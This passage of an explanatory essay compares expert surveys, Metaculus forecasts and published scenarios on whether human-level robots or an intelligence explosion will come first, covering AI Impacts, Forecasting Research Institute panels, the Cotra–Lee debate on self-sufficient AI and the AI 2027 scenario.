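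This is a serious mistake for anyone using the survey to predict whether robots or an intelligence explosion will come first, because the order depends largely on how quickly abstract work advances compared with physical work, and the researchers misjudged that. They could still be right about when robots will wire houses.

### What researchers expect after human-level AI

Asking forecasters what would follow if one event happened reveals more about whether they think two events are connected than asking when they expect each one. Dates alone can't show this, because a person might expect robot plumbers and an intelligence explosion in the same year for unrelated reasons. Even answers to the better question only show what informed people believe, and they could all be wrong about whether the two events are linked.

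AI Impacts did ask what would follow high-level machine intelligence. This is close to the claim about robots, because machines that beat people at every task would also beat them at plumbing. These are the median answers from 2023, as given in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023):

| After machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
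|---|---|---|
| Technology improves dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast | 20% | 80% |
| Machines are vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

The typical respondent therefore expected a dramatic speed-up eventually, but probably not at once. The ten-year limit falls between the survey's two-year and 30-year dates, so the survey doesn't show whether most respondents expected human-level machine intelligence and the speed-up to arrive together. But few people who thought the two had to arrive together would give only a 20 per cent chance of a speed-up within two years. The median answers also imply a 20 per cent chance of no such speed-up even after 30 years.

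Different people answered the two questions, but the second set of numbers is lower at both dates. This suggests some researchers can imagine technology advancing ten times as fast without machines that are vastly better than people. Hanson would be more likely than Vinge to agree with them.

A third group rated how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. In the version they read, AI does nearly all research and development, and the resulting feedback loop makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of the 299 people who answered, 29 per cent rated the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 24 per cent gave it about an even chance, and 47 per cent rated it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median answer was about an even chance in both 2016 and 2022.

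All these questions start from machines that already beat people at every task, so the answers reveal little about people who agree with Yudkowsky that the explosion will come before capable robots. Such machines would also beat people at AI research. A robot with only an ordinary person's abilities, like the robot plumber, could arrive years earlier.

In a smaller survey that considered only research, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, whether AI could progress as much in two of the next few years as it did between 2018 and 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they gave this an 18 per cent chance if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. The sample was very small, but the respondents had thought about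 the subject, and most did not expect automated research to triple the pace of progress that soon.

### AGI with and without a body

Forecasts of AGI often leave out physical work. On the forecasting site Metaculus, one popular question about "weakly general" AI requires a machine to pass tests of language, school mathematics and a video game. A stricter question also requires the system to use a robot to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from ordinary instructions. In 2025, the typical forecast for the stricter question was roughly five years later than for the weaker one.

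The model car task can't account for all of that gap, because the stricter question also requires a long adversarial Turing test and harder programming. Assembling the car is also easier than plumbing, since the parts come with instructions and are easy to reach. Still, if forecasters had expected physical skill to take a generation longer than mental skill, they would have put the dates much further apart.

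Metaculus users are also optimistic about robots that are far from human level. On the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, 112 forecasters gave a 74 per cent chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. Such a robot could be useful in a home even if it couldn't finish an unfamiliar repair.

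The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts uses a definition of AGI that doesn't require a body. An AI system has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job, on at least 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in spring 2026 gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

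These dates are no earlier than the 2047 that AI Impacts found for every task, including physical ones. Leaving out physical work should make AGI easier to reach, so the experts' later date must have another cause. The two groups are made up of different people, and the panel's question counts AGI as having arrived only when a majority agrees that it has. Such differences can easily outweigh the effect of including or excluding physical work.

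The same experts gave, on average, a 24 per cent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of agriculture and an 11 per cent chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Together that is a 35 per cent chance of something one could reasonably call a break in history. Yet their median forecasts imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because it mixes averages with medians, but it suggests that many of them think a break could come without AGI, let alone robots with human-level intelligence.

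Two founders of Google DeepMind expect AGI much sooner. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Demis Hassabis expected it within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In November Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50 per cent, and provisionally at 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He defines Minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do.

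Neither definition requires a body, although their company also builds AI models for robots. Even if both men are right about the dates, there could still be no robot plumbers in 2029. Legg's definition is especially relevant to premise 2 because it sets the standard at a typical person. If a system met that standard and could not improve AI, that would be direct evidence that ordinary human intelligence isn't enough to set off an intelligence explosion.

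### AI that could manage without people

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecasts when we will have what she calls self-sufficient AI, a milestone that depends heavily on robots. AI systems would reach it when they had enough mines, factories, chip plants and robots to keep themselves running and grow their numbers without human labour. In the Asterisk discussion *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra says this is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

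Self-sufficient AI would have to do physical work such as plumbing and also expand physical production. A robot plumber would not by itself expand production, so Cotra and Lee disagree partly about how long human-level robots could exist before they transformed the economy.

Lee bases his argument on simpler machines. He visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company behind them was much bigger, but most places still had no such robots. He thinks this problem is worse for humanoids. A robot might have excellent hands and still be uneconomic if a motor in its elbow wears out every week. He expects that even with a prototype that had every human ability, it would take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion cheap, durable robots.

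Cotra thinks the main problem with today's humanoids is their intelligence. The world already makes thousands of them a year, perhaps tens of thousands, and better AI could make those bodies useful. She also asks whether one should simply extrapolate if production doubles every year. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, production would reach about ten million a year in ten years and 100 million in a little over 13, which is within Lee's range. So Cotra and Lee could agree on how fast production grows and still disagree about when that growth starts, how many robots are enough, and whether self-sufficient AI has to rely on humanoids. Cotra thinks superintelligent AI might instead invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

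They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings cause which faults. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this work because automating it is profitable, and that a generally intelligent machine could work out the rest by reading and experimenting. Her reply is stronger for chip factories, where automation is most profitable, than for the many small suppliers they depend on, for which fewer people would bother to collect training data.

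If Lee is right about production, people could have robot plumbers for 10 to 20 years before there were enough robots to replace human labour. Growth might become explosive sooner, since robots don't have to do every job first. But of these forecasts, his is the clearest case for a long period in which human-level robots work in a fairly ordinary world.

Lee also expects a stage in which AI directs human workers, like the first of the three stages that Davidson and MacAskill describe. He thinks this would be possible at least a decade before robots could do everything affordably. He thinks it would require tens of millions of people, because someone has to be on site when, for example, a machine gets stuck at a mine in Chile. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough if millions of robots did most of the work.

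### Scenarios in which research comes first

Some forecasters write out a possible future year by year. The best known of these scenarios is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon become superintelligent. They then help design robots and run factories in special economic zones. In one of the two endings, the robot economy has outgrown those zones by early 2030.

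In this scenario, the intelligence explosion leads to the robots. The scenario therefore supports the idea that the two arrive at about the same time, but not that robots cause the singularity. The gap of two or three years is an assumption about how quickly superintelligent AI could turn designs into working factories, and Lee's objections about wear, repairs and unwritten knowledge apply to that step.

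A detailed story is less likely to come true than any one of its parts, and its dates are not necessarily its authors' best guess. Lifland's own median date for AGI was around 2031 when Epoch AI compared his views with those of Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away.

Recent results give some reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress in software. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 per cent of the problems in a difficult programming test in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 solved 33 per cent of one set of the test's problems. There is no comparable result for household repair, so experts may have underestimated progress in automating research but not in robotics. If so, an intelligence explosion would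 be more likely to come before robots with human-level intelligence.

However, accuracy in the short term doesn't show whose long-term view is right. People can agree about next year's programming scores and still disagree by decades about when a machine will be able to fix a leak. In Epoch AI's survey about AI progress in 2025, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 made slightly more accurate forecasts than those who expected it by then, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.
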